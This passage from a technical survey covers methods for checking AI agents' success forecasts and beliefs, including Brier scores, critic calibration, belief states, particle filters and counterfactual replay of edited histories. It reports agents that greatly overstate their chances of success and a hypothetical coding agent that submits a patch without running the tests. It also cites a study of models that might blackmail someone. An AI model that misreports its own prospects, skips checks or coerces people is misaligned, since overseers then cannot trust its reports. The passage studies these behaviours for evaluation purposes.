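The first term is the same for every forecaster, and the second is zero only if $c = p$. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by giving the true probability, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. It needs only one outcome per forecast, so investigators can also compute it from the logs of agents they can't rerun. The first term makes a single score hard to judge, but investigators can compare it with 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

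### Critics with a new output or extra information

*Start Classifying* has the critic output probabilities for 101 narrow ranges of value instead of a single number, and training uses the mean of that distribution. The audit covered four points in each attempt at a set of competition problems, and each reference value was estimated from 256 rollouts. The new critic's Brier score was 19% lower than the ordinary critic's, and its expected calibration error was 18% lower. The largest difference was on states where success was possible but less likely than failure. There the ordinary critic scored 0.296, which is worse than always answering 50%, and the new critic scored 0.121.

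*Start Classifying* also reports more balanced training signals, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy, since a critic that always output 0.5 would be perfectly balanced. The signal is the final result (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus the critic's value. It averaged +0.23 for successful attempts and −0.60 for failed ones with the ordinary critic, and +0.46 and −0.47 with the new critic. These averages imply that the ordinary critic gave successful attempts an average value of 0.77 and failed ones 0.60, while the new critic gave them 0.54 and 0.47. The new critic may therefore have improved calibration while separating successes from failures less clearly. The comparison is rough because the two critics trained alongside different policies.

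*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic more information instead. When evaluating one attempt, the critic also receives other attempts at the same problem, labelled as right or wrong. If all the others failed, it receives the correct answer as well. Near the end of an attempt, this critic's mean squared error against 256 rollouts was about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for an ordinary PPO critic. Noise in the rollout estimates adds at most 0.001 to either figure, which is too little to explain the difference.

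The gain was smaller for changes within an attempt. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was about 0.2 for the better-informed critic and close to zero for the ordinary one during the most common kinds of reasoning. Liang and colleagues ran these tests on their training problems, so the results don't show how well either critic would do on new problems.

### Agents that overestimate their own success

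An agent's stated confidence is often less accurate than a critic's value estimates. In addition to the reviews of finished repairs described earlier, Kaddour and colleagues collected forecasts of success before the attempt, from agents that had seen only the task and the code. They also told some reviewers to look for bugs. Overconfidence in the table is the average forecast minus the true success rate, in percentage points.

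| Model and true success rate | Forecast | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the attempt | 35 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| | Review | 39 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| | Search for bugs | 26 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the attempt | 77 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | Review | 55 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| | Search for bugs | 40 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the attempt | 37 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
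| | Review | 34 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | Search for bugs | 20 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before the attempt averaged 99%, even higher than the 77% in its ordinary reviews. All nine Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would have produced.

Each task had only one outcome, but that is enough to establish a large average bias. With 100 tasks, a measured success rate of 22% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so sampling error can't account for a gap of 55 points. Comparisons between the methods are much less certain. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Kaddour and colleagues found it suggestive that all three models distinguished successes from failures better before seeing the repair, but none of the differences was statistically significant. All three models have successors,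 so the figures may not describe current agents.

The results for agents told to search for bugs show why calibration and discrimination need separate tests. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this instruction lowered confidence by about the same amount for good and bad repairs (0.11 and 0.12), so it reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 without helping to tell them apart. Rescaling the original forecasts with a fitted curve reduced the error to 0.01, which is possible even if nearly all the adjusted forecasts are close to the true success rate of 35%. For the other two models, confidence fell more for bad repairs, which suggests that the search found real faults, but these differences could be due to chance.

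Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each attempt. For Claude Opus 4.5, average confidence fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%, going from much too high to somewhat too low. Confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failing runs, and the AUROC at the last two points was 0.52, so a drop in confidence during a failing run doesn't show that the agent noticed its mistake.

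### Foresight or an easy task

A good AUROC does not show that an agent's confidence reflects how its current attempt is going. Hathidara distinguishes three reasons why confidence at a given step might predict success: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the episode is near its end. To illustrate the last reason, suppose successful episodes last 10 steps and failed ones run to a limit of 50. Any step after the tenth belongs to a failure. A rule based only on the step number, with lower confidence for later steps, has an AUROC of 0.9.

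Hathidara therefore calculates AUROC in four ways:

- The pooled version compares all steps from successful episodes with all steps from failed ones.
- The between-task version averages the confidence for each task, so it measures only whether the agent recognises easy tasks.
- The within-task version compares successful and failed attempts at the same task.
- The depth-matched version does the same, but only between steps with the same number.

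Only the depth-matched version isolates foresight about the attempt itself. Hathidara also calculates the scores for the first three steps alone, before the episode's length can reveal much.

In the first set of experiments, Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter model on recorded runs in three text-based environments and rewarded it for confidence with a good Brier score. Each task had only one run, so only the pooled version was available. The last column below shows what remained after Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that step number and output length could predict.

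| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Step number and output length alone | Trained confidence with these removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In two of the three environments, the simple baseline beat the trained confidence. Training did add something beyond the baseline, since the last column is well above 0.5, while the untrained model's confidence was close to chance after the same adjustment. But the recorded runs came from the untrained model, so these figures measure how well the trained model predicts a different policy's success, not its own.

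A second set of experiments avoided this by training an agent on its own live runs in ALFWorld. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Over the first three steps, the pooled AUROC rose by between 0.05 and 0.10 under four versions of the reward, each with a single training run. It rose by 0.02 in a control that rewarded only the correct format, which could easily be chance. The gain came mainly because the agent got better at recognising, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It had more difficulty telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, though it showed early signs of doing so in TextWorld.

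The critic models that Chen and colleagues studied had the same weakness. They estimated a problem's difficulty about as well as a group average did, but added little about the particular attempt. A low estimate at step 12 is therefore poor evidence that an agent "realised at step 12 that it was failing", even if the agent's estimates score well overall. A better test is to run the task several times and check whether the estimate at step 12 is lower in the attempts that go on to fail.

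### Whose expectation the number is

If a critic outputs 0.9 and only 30% of rollouts succeed, the critic's estimate is wrong. Whether the agent also wrongly expected to succeed depends on whether it acts on that estimate. Q-learning agents act on their value estimates, so the errors that van Hasselt and colleagues found could change their choices directly. In PPO, the critic only helps to train the agent, and as Qi and colleagues point out, developers then discard it.

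Even during training, a policy can improve while its critic's value estimates are poor. Li and colleagues restate the standard result that subtracting a number from the final reward leaves the average policy update unchanged, provided that the number doesn't depend on which token the policy chooses next. The probabilities of all possible tokens must add up to 1, so an equal push on all of them cancels out. A critic that is 0.3 too high everywhere can therefore make individual updates noisier without changing their average direction. In practice, PPO learns from limited batches and restricts large updates, so the critic's errors do affect the policy, but they are not evidence that the policy has false expectations. Liang and colleagues' critic even takes as input labelled attempts that the policy never receives, so its more accurate values can't simply be the policy's own.

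A model's stated confidence can depend heavily on how the model is asked. For one repair that Kaddour and colleagues describe, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success, while a reviewer instructed to find problems gave 25%.

Stated confidence can also miss information that the model's other outputs contain. Hathidara found that before training, the spread of the model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three environments. After training, stated confidence was the better predictor. However, a good Brier score can't show whether the stated number guides the agent's actions. If the agent writes "20%" and then submits its work just as it would have at 90%, the number probably plays little part in the decision to submit.

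## When the agent sees less than the simulator

Restoring a simulator to an earlier moment also restores facts that the agent had no way of knowing. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or right door. An agent without any clue opens the left door and gets a reward of 1 if the prize is there and 0 otherwise. Just before opening the door, it predicts a return of 0.5. To check this, an investigator restores the simulator's full state from that moment and runs 1,000 rollouts. They all return 1 if the prize was on the left in the original run, and 0 if it was on the right. The prediction looks wrong by 0.5 in either case, although the agent could not have made a better one.

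More rollouts don't help, because the prize is in the same place in all of them. The noise correction for squared errors doesn't help either, because it removes only the variation between rollouts from the same state, and these rollouts don't vary.

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, gives a very similar example. Two situations give rewards of 1 and 0, but a learner that can't tell them apart treats them as a single situation with a value of 0.5. Jiang concludes that a value depends on where we draw the line between agent and environment. Loading a copy of the simulator's memory and reproducing only what the agent observed and did are both valid resets, but they correspond to different boundaries. The investigator should load the full state to check the claim "this run was going to succeed", but needs the value of the agent's history of observations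 and actions to check the claim "the agent's prediction was accurate given what it knew".

### The value of a history

The value of a history is the average value of all the hidden states that fit it, weighted by the belief state:

$$V^{\pi}(h) = \sum_s b(s \mid h)\, V^{\pi}(h, s)$$

Here $b(s \mid h)$ is the probability of hidden state $s$ given history $h$, and $V^{\pi}(h,s)$ is the expected return when the environment is in $s$ and the agent has history $h$. For the two doors, this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The robot at the desk has glanced into the left drawer and seen no key, so its belief state gives a probability of 1/3 that the key is in the left drawer and 2/3 that it is in the right. If it opens the right drawer, it has a 2/3 chance of finding the key.

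$V^{\pi}(h,s)$ must include the history because the agent's later actions depend on it. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or right door. In half of all episodes, the agent first finds a note giving the prize's location and opens that door. In the other half, it finds no note and opens the left door. The state with the prize on the left has a value of 1 because the agent always gets it, and the state with the prize on the right has a value of 0.5 because only agents with a note get it. Averaging these values gives 0.75 for an agent without a note, but its actual chance of getting the prize is 0.5.

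In *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Baisero and Amato (2021) study critics that receive the simulator's hidden state during training. They prove the formula above and show that averaging plain state values is generally biased. In one task, Heaven-Hell, the agent must choose a direction at a fork and can find out which is right only by visiting a priest first. Agents learned to solve the task's two versions only when the critic received both the history and the hidden state. An investigator should likewise restore the agent's memory or context along with every hidden state they try.

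Resetting to the full state still lets an investigator find out which of two predictors is better when both see only the history. The average squared error of a prediction against full-state values equals its squared error against the value of the history plus the variance of the full-state values, which is 0.25 for the two doors. As with the Brier score, this variance is the same for both predictors, so it doesn't change which one has the lower error. But the investigator can't treat the total as a predictor's own error, because it includes that variance.

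Calibration checks over many runs also work, because the true hidden state of each run is one draw from the belief state. Baisero and Amato note that any other draw would serve equally well in theory. Over many two-door games, agents that predict 0.5 find the prize about half the time, so their predictions are well calibrated.

Restoring a coding agent's sandbox to its state after step 40 also restores files that the agent hasn't opened and tests that it can't see, so the rollouts measure its chance of success on this particular repository. To measure its chance given only its context, the investigator would need other realistic repositories in which the same 40 steps would have produced the same output. Checking many forecasts across many tasks is much easier, and may be the only practical check for a coding agent. The maths problems used to test critics avoid this difficulty, because the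 text of a problem determines its answer.

### Finding hidden states that fit the history

When a simulator is available, the investigator can estimate a history's value by running rollouts. Before each one, they should draw a new hidden state from the belief state and restore the agent's history along with it.

In a small environment, the Bayes filter computes the belief state exactly. After action $a$ and observation $o$, it updates the probability of each possible new state $s'$:

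$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'') \sum_s T(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}$$

$T$ is the probability that the environment moves from one state to another, and $O$ is the probability of the observation in the new state. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the desk, the key doesn't move, so only $O$ changes the belief. The camera misses a key half the time. If the robot glances into the left drawer again and still sees nothing, the weights are 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 for the left and 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 for the right. The probability of the left drawer falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

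With $n$ hidden states, one update can take about $n^2$ multiplications. Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, use a version of the game Battleship with about $10^{18}$ states, for which this is hopeless. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment with hidden states.)

Rejection sampling needs only a simulator that can run forward. The investigator restarts the simulator for each run, feeds it the recorded actions, and keeps the final hidden state only if every observation matches the record. Out of 1,000 simulated desks, about 500 have the key on the left, and the camera misses it in about 250 of those. These 250 runs and the 500 with the key on the right match the record, so the key is on the left in about one third of the 750 matching runs.

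This method is exact, but it soon requires too much computation as the history grows. If each observation matches half the time, a 20-step history takes about a million attempts per accepted state, and a 40-step history takes about a trillion. A coding agent's tool output may include timestamps and random identifiers, so an exact match could be practically impossible even after a few steps.

Particle filters match the history one step at a time instead of all at once. Silver and Veness represent the belief state with a collection of sampled states, called particles. After each real action and observation, they pick a particle at random and simulate the action from it. If the simulated observation matches the real one, they add the resulting state to a new collection. They repeat this until the new collection is full. With 1,000 particles and simulated observations that match half the time,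 tracking 40 real steps takes about 80,000 simulated steps.

The collection of particles approaches the true belief state as it grows, but a small collection can lose every state that fits the history. Silver and Veness therefore also add altered copies of existing particles. In their version of Pac-Man, they moved one or two ghosts to random places and accepted the result if it fitted the last observation. This helped their program play, but the new state may not fit earlier observations. An investigator who uses such shortcuts has to check whether they bias the reference value.

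### Choosing an approximate sampler

*Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (Jiang, 2025) addresses how to choose among several approximate samplers when nobody can compute the exact belief state. The solution uses the simulator's record of its hidden states. If the simulator runs from the start without resets, the hidden state at each step is a correct draw from the belief state for the history so far.

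Each history usually comes with just one such draw, so Jiang pools the evidence from many histories. To compare two samplers, the method trains a classifier on each history to distinguish their draws, then applies it to the true hidden state and to new draws from both samplers. The better sampler is the one whose draws get the same average classification as the true states. Suppose one sampler for the desk gives each drawer a probability of 1/2, and another gives the right-hand drawer 2/3. A good classifier will attribute "right" to the second sampler. The key is in the right-hand drawer in 2/3 of the true states, which matches the second sampler's draws.

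Jiang calls this latent state-based selection. The alternative, observation-based selection, simulates one more step from each sampled hidden state and compares the resulting observation with the one that occurred. Its advantage is that it ignores hidden variables that never affect what the agent sees. However, a sampler can predict every next observation correctly and still give a wrong reference value.

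For example, suppose the two-door game starts in a short corridor, and the agent walks to the doors and opens the left one. A sampler always puts the prize on the left while the agent is in the corridor, but chooses either side with equal probability once the agent is at the doors. This sampler passes the observation-based test perfectly, because the next observation from the corridor is two closed doors wherever the prize is, and at the doors the sampler is correct. But if the investigator draws a hidden state in the corridor and runs the simulator from there, the prize is always on the left, so the estimated value is 1 instead of 0.5.

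Jiang calls this usual procedure a single-reset rollout. In a repeated-reset rollout, the investigator replaces the hidden state after every step with a new draw based on the history up to that point. In the corridor example, the new draw at the doors corrects the mistake, and the estimated value is 0.5.

A single reset and repeated resets give the same distribution of results when the belief state is exact, but repeated resets can cause much larger errors when the sampler is approximate. In another of Jiang's examples, the simulator draws the waiting time until the next event after each event occurs. The sampler wrongly assumes that the next event is always about to happen. If the events are four steps apart and the last one was two steps ago, a single reset makes the next event come one step early, after which the simulator produces the correct waiting times. Repeated resets make an event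 happen at every step.

| Example | Right answer | Single reset | Repeated resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the prize, from the corridor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Number of events in the next 12 steps | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Jiang proves bounds on these errors. Let $\epsilon$ be the sampler's average error, measured as the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If $\epsilon$ measures error in the hidden state, a single reset gives an average value error of at most $\epsilon$ times the largest possible return. If it measures error only in the next observation, the guarantee requires repeated resets, and the bound also grows with the number of remaining steps. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, returns between 0 and 1, and 40 steps left, the first bound is 0.02 and the second is 0.8. For reference values, selecting a sampler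 by its hidden states and drawing once per rollout is therefore usually better.

These theoretical results assume that one of the candidate samplers is exact. The bounds are also averages over histories produced by the test policy. If that policy takes each of the agent's actions half as often as the agent does, the bound for a single reset can grow by a factor of about 1,000 after ten steps. The simplest precaution is to test the samplers on the agent's own histories.

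### How much of the belief state a trained agent holds

The belief state can also be a standard for judging an agent's beliefs about hidden facts. If the robot at the desk reports a 70% chance that the key is on the left, we can compare this with the correct figure of one third. If an agent doesn't report probabilities, we have to look in its memory for information about the hidden facts.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) compared agents trained on families of tasks with ideal Bayesian agents. On simple prediction and gambling tasks, the two kinds of agent behaved alike, and their internal computations were similar enough for one to approximately simulate the other.

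Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied a wider class of problems. They trained Q-learning agents with five types of recurrent network and measured the mutual information between each network's memory and the exact or approximate belief state. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. They estimated mutual information with another neural network, which in theory gives a lower bound.

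In the T-Maze used by Lambrechts and colleagues, the agent sees at the start whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and has to remember this until it gets there. In the stochastic version, 30% of moves go in a random direction. In Mountain Hike, the agent tries to reach a mountain top using only a noisy measurement of its altitude. The varying version also hides the direction it is facing. Both versions of Mountain Hike have continuous states, so the researchers approximated the belief state with a particle filter.

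In every environment, the mutual information increased during training, and agents with more of it tended to earn higher returns:

| Environment | Correlation between information and return | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, corridor length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, corridor length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Stochastic T-Maze, corridor length 50 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
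| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The correlations include agents at different stages of training. Information and return both rise during training, so the correlations don't establish that better beliefs caused the higher returns.

The T-Maze with a corridor length of 50 has 102 possible states before the end, one for each combination of 51 positions and two treasure locations. An optimal agent visits them equally often, so complete knowledge of the state amounts to log₂ 102, or about 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return.

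But the agent's position alone accounts for 5.67 of these bits, and the treasure's location for just one. An agent with 5.5 bits could know its position almost perfectly and have forgotten where the treasure is. With a score of 6.5, at least 0.8 bits must concern the treasure, if the estimate is accurate. To support a claim like "the agent remembers that the treasure is up", an investigator should measure the information about that fact separately.

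In another experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues separated different parts of the belief state by adding hidden variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, the agent's memory came to hold less information about these variables and more about the useful ones. A trained agent may therefore have no belief about some hidden facts, and this isn't necessarily a fault.

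Mutual information also can't show whether the agent's belief is correct. If an agent's memory contained 2/3 wherever the right probability was 1/3, and 1/3 wherever it was 2/3, the mutual information would be just as high. It can't show that the agent uses the information either. Showing that requires decoding the memory and intervening on it.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measures something closer to correctness in language models. It compares changes in a model's beliefs with the changes that Bayes' rule requires, using both the beliefs the model states and those decoded from its activations. In the early rounds of strategic games, the decoded beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones, but this agreement weakened over long interactions. The score is a correlation, so a model that always changed its beliefs by half the correct amount would still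 get a perfect score.

### When the agent and the posterior disagree

Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is what the agent should believe given a particular model of the environment. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) gives each set of model parameters its own belief state, and only the true parameters produce the true belief state.

A difference between the agent's belief and the posterior can be due to the investigator's mistake. Suppose the robot's camera misses a key one time in ten, but the investigator assumes it misses half the time. After the robot glances once at the left drawer and detects no key, the investigator computes a probability of 1/3 that the key is there, while the correct figure is 1/11. A robot that has learned its camera's true miss rate would be right to disagree with the investigator's figure.

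The starting probabilities matter too. If the key was on the left in 80% of the training episodes, a robot that reasons correctly from them will put the probability that it is on the left at 2/3 after the glance, with the camera that misses half the keys. That is too high for a desk where both drawers are equally likely, although the robot used the new evidence correctly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) deals with this by giving all the agents it compares the same starting probabilities.

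Comparing an agent with Bayesian reference agents also separates poor reasoning from poor choice of evidence. A language-model agent chooses experiments and updates its beliefs about a scientific question. One Bayesian reference agent receives the same evidence as the model, so any difference between their beliefs comes from the updating. A second reference agent chooses its own experiments, which shows what better choices could have achieved.

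In a simulator, the investigator can score both the agent and the reference against the true hidden states to find out which is wrong. Among forecasts that use only the history, the exact posterior has the best (lowest) expected Brier score. With the good camera, the correct forecast of 1/11 scores about 0.08 on average, and the investigator's 1/3 scores about 0.14. If an agent reliably scores better than the investigator's posterior, the posterior is wrong or the agent has information that the investigator left out.

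Such tests are much weaker without a record of the hidden states. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) proposes checking an agent's beliefs, forecasts and actions separately, and tries this on an agent that manages investments. A language model estimated the probabilities of five market states, including "AI Boom", "Inflation Shock" and "Crisis". Dixon evaluated these beliefs with the Brier score, a logarithmic score, and a coverage test, which checks whether the average probability given to a state matches how often it occurs.

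| Market state | Average probability | Frequency | Brier score | Score for always forecasting the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Boom | 7% | 28% | 0.255 | 0.201 |
| Inflation Shock | 17% | 17% | 0.142 | 0.139 |
| Crisis | 55% | 33% | 0.336 | 0.222 |

Dixon describes the calibration for Inflation Shock as almost perfect, but only the averages match. Always forecasting one sixth would have given a slightly better Brier score, so there is no sign that the model's forecasts distinguished periods with such a shock from periods without one. The coverage test also failed to reject the beliefs about Crisis at the usual 5% level, despite a gap of 22 percentage points, because there were only 18 periods.

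Nobody observes the true market state, which is a more basic problem. Dixon assigned the labels from later returns and therefore treats the results as exploratory. The category "Crisis" may also cover several kinds of trouble. The gap could therefore come from the model's reasoning, the labels, or the list of states. The same tests would be much more informative in a simulator that records the hidden state at the moment the agent states its belief.

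## Changing one thing and replaying the rest

An agent can hold an accurate belief that doesn't affect what it does. Many claims about expectations are explanations of the form "it did X because it expected Y". Suppose a coding agent submits a patch without running the tests, and a colleague says it skipped them because it expected them to time out. We could use rollouts to measure how often the agent skips tests, and we could run the tests to see whether they time out. But neither result would show whether expecting a timeout influenced the agent's decision.

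Counterfactual replay can test whether an expectation caused an action. If the agent skipped the tests because it expected a timeout, it should skip them less often when replayed with all evidence of a timeout removed from its history.

### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Restore the agent and its environment to the moment before X.
2. Alter only the evidence for Y in the agent's history.
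3. Let the same agent continue several times, with new random numbers each time, and count how often it does X.
4. Do the same with the history unchanged. This is the placebo replay.

When an agent reasons in writing, the investigator has to restore it to a moment before it starts reasoning about X. If the context already contains "the tests will time out again, so I'll submit", deleting the original timeout message leaves the most important evidence in place. The investigator should also look for later messages that repeat the information.

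The simplest version covers a single decision. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, use it to find out whether an agent failed because of how its scaffold presented information. They keep the run fixed up to a decision, edit only the context the model sees, and sample several actions from the original context and several from the edited one. They don't execute these actions, so they need no sandbox. The comparison can show that the edit changes the next action, but not that it changes the outcome.

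The placebo is necessary because agents often act differently when rerun. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs by teams of language-model agents working on web tasks. When they reran the tasks from the start, the same failure recurred 68% of the time, even at temperature 0. When they replayed the recorded model and tool replies up to a chosen point and regenerated only the rest, it recurred 81% of the time. An investigator who had edited something at that point without running a placebo might have credited the edit for the 19% of cases in which the failure did not recur.

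Both sets of runs should start from the same restored state, so that a fault in the restoration affects both and the comparison is still valid for the restored situation. Showing that it also applies to the original run requires a replay certificate, because restored copies can agree with one another and still differ from the live run.

### Four ways to change a history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four kinds of history change. The examples in the table are for the agent that skipped its tests.

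| Change | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired: correct an error or substitute an error-free history | Replace the timeout with a normal test result | Does the action depend on the error? |
| Re-attributed: keep the text and change its source | Present the agent's own note about the timeout as a message from the user | Does it matter who said it? |
| Length-matched: substitute harmless text of the same length | Replace the long timeout log with an equally long installation log | Is the cause the content or the length? |
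| Injected: add an error, an outdated value or a summary | Insert a timeout into a run that had none | Is this evidence enough to produce the action? |

Repairing and injecting can give different results. An agent might skip the tests after a timeout or when it is short of steps. Injecting a timeout would then make it skip them more often, while removing one from a run that is short of steps might change nothing.

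The source of a message can strongly affect how a model responds to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), which moved wrong claims, unchanged, from a model's own thoughts into messages from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. So if an investigator replaces an agent's mistaken note with a correction from the user, the change in either content or source could explain the result.

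*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models played repeated games where everyone gains from cooperation but each player is tempted to defect. Replacing most of an 80-round history with invented records of cooperation, while keeping its length the same, raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%, with smaller effects in weaker models. Since the length didn't change, the content of the history must have caused the increase.

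An edit can also have little effect because it looks out of place. *Thought Branches* (2025) edited models' written reasoning in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other contexts had almost no effect, and the models often ignored or quickly overwrote them. Replacements the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. A null result from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that the agent doesn't depend on the information. For tool results, a real message from another run is probably a safer replacement than one the investigator wrote.

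### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the coding agent ran the tests at step 12, before changing any code, and they timed out because a background job was slowing down the machine. That job has since ended. At step 40, the agent submits its patch without running the tests again. An investigator restores the moment before it starts to consider submitting, and runs 100 rollouts with each of three histories. These are invented results:

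| History | Rollouts in which the agent skips the tests |
|---|---|
| Unchanged (placebo) | 60 of 100 |
| Repaired: at step 12, the tests finish in 40 seconds | 30 of 100 |
| Length-matched: an installation log replaces the timeout log | 33 of 100 |

Repairing the history reduces skipping by 30 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 13. The repaired history is also shorter, because a timeout produces a long log. The length-matched version gives almost the same result, so the shorter history probably isn't the main reason for the drop.

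Without the placebo, the effect would look larger than it is. The agent skipped the tests in the original run and ran them in 70% of the repaired replays, but it also ran them in 40% of the placebo replays. The colleague's explanation is incomplete, because the agent still skipped the tests in 30% of the repaired replays, which contained no sign of a timeout.

Detecting small effects takes far more runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed, but not carried out, an experiment with eight versions of the history. They estimate that with 288 restored states and three runs per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 8 to 10 points.

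### Repairing the history without repairing the world

In this example, the machine's state at step 40 is compatible with all three histories, because the background job has ended. Often, though, the event has also changed the environment. Suppose the agent deleted a configuration file at step 12. If the investigator removes the deletion from the history but leaves the file missing, the replays measure the effect of what the agent is shown, given that the file is gone. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this a controlled direct effect. The replays don't measure how the run would have gone if the agent had never deleted the file.

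Answering that broader question requires going back to before the deletion, or changing the history and the files together. Editing the history while the file is still missing may also create a situation that could never occur naturally. The agent might look for the file, fail to find it, and spend several steps working out why.

The state in which an agent's past mistakes leave the world can account for much of the damage they do. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on a series of bugs in one repository. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the repository was in a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work. Their mistakes would still be in the code even if they were removed from the agents' context.

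For a claim about what the agent expected, the right question is often how the edit changes its next action. If the edited history mentions a file that doesn't exist, the file's absence can't influence that action unless the agent has already seen some sign of it. The mismatch between the history and the environment starts to matter once the agent looks at the environment again, so the investigator should either compare the first decision after the edit with the original one or make the environment match the edited history.

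### What usually happens and what would have happened that time

In the invented results, the agent runs the tests in 70% of replays with the repaired history. This rate measures what the agent usually does after the repair. A different question is whether it would have run the tests in the original run, given the same chance events, if it had seen no timeout. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) use the term "interventional distribution" for the first, forward-looking kind of question and "counterfactual distribution" for the second, retrospective kind.

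We can see why the answers can differ by treating the agent's luck as a ticket numbered from 1 to 100. With the original history, 60 of the tickets make the agent skip the tests, and with the repaired history, 30 do. The original run drew one of the 60. Anywhere from none to all of the 30 could be among those 60, so the probability that the agent would have skipped the tests anyway could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. More replays can't narrow this range, because each one draws a new ticket.

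Oberst and Sontag show that even a complete description of all the probabilities in an environment doesn't determine what would have happened in a particular case. They therefore add an assumption called counterfactual stability. If outcome $i$ occurred, the changed situation can produce outcome $j$ instead only if the change increased the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this assumption. It chooses the outcome with the highest total of log probability and noise:

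$$\text{outcome} = \arg\max_j \left(\log p_j + g_j\right), \qquad g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$$

Each $u_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1. To study a past event, the investigator draws many sets of noise values, keeps those that reproduce the original outcome, and applies them to the new probabilities. In the example, the agent would have had a 50% chance of running the tests that time, compared with 70% in new replays.

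This assumption cannot be tested with data, and it may be false. Suppose downloads from each of two servers fail half the time, and a download from server A fails. Counterfactual stability implies that it would also have failed from server B. This is right if the agent's own network caused the failure, but wrong if the servers fail independently.

With more than two outcomes, the Gumbel-max model can also give odd answers. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives an example in which an outcome was possible but did not occur, yet the model makes it more likely in the changed situation (65% instead of 60%). The paper proposes calculating bounds that hold for every causal model compatible with the data. Without further assumptions, the bounds in this example run from 0 to 100%, so the paper adds counterfactual stability and a rule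 that excludes such increases, which together narrow the answer to exactly 60%.

Estimating the probabilities adds more uncertainty, which *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) includes in the bounds. In the invented example, 100 replays per history give margins of error of about 10 percentage points on the 60% and 9 on the 30%. Including these margins raises the upper limit on the chance of skipping anyway from 50% to almost 80%.

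An investigator who controls the agent's sampler can record the noise instead of guessing it. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) uses a Gumbel-max sampler and stores the state of the random-number generator at every token. In the paper's example, a model generates the answer that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If "blue" is changed to "purple" and the rest is generated with new noise, the next text is a thank-you to the user for asking. With the original noise, it is a description of purple as the colour of lavender. Reusing only the seed is not enough, because the edited text is supplied as input rather than sampled, so the random draws no longer line up with the same token positions.

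*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for sampling plausible noise values from the finished text if nobody recorded the original noise. The method again assumes a Gumbel-max sampler, and other values could also have produced the same text.

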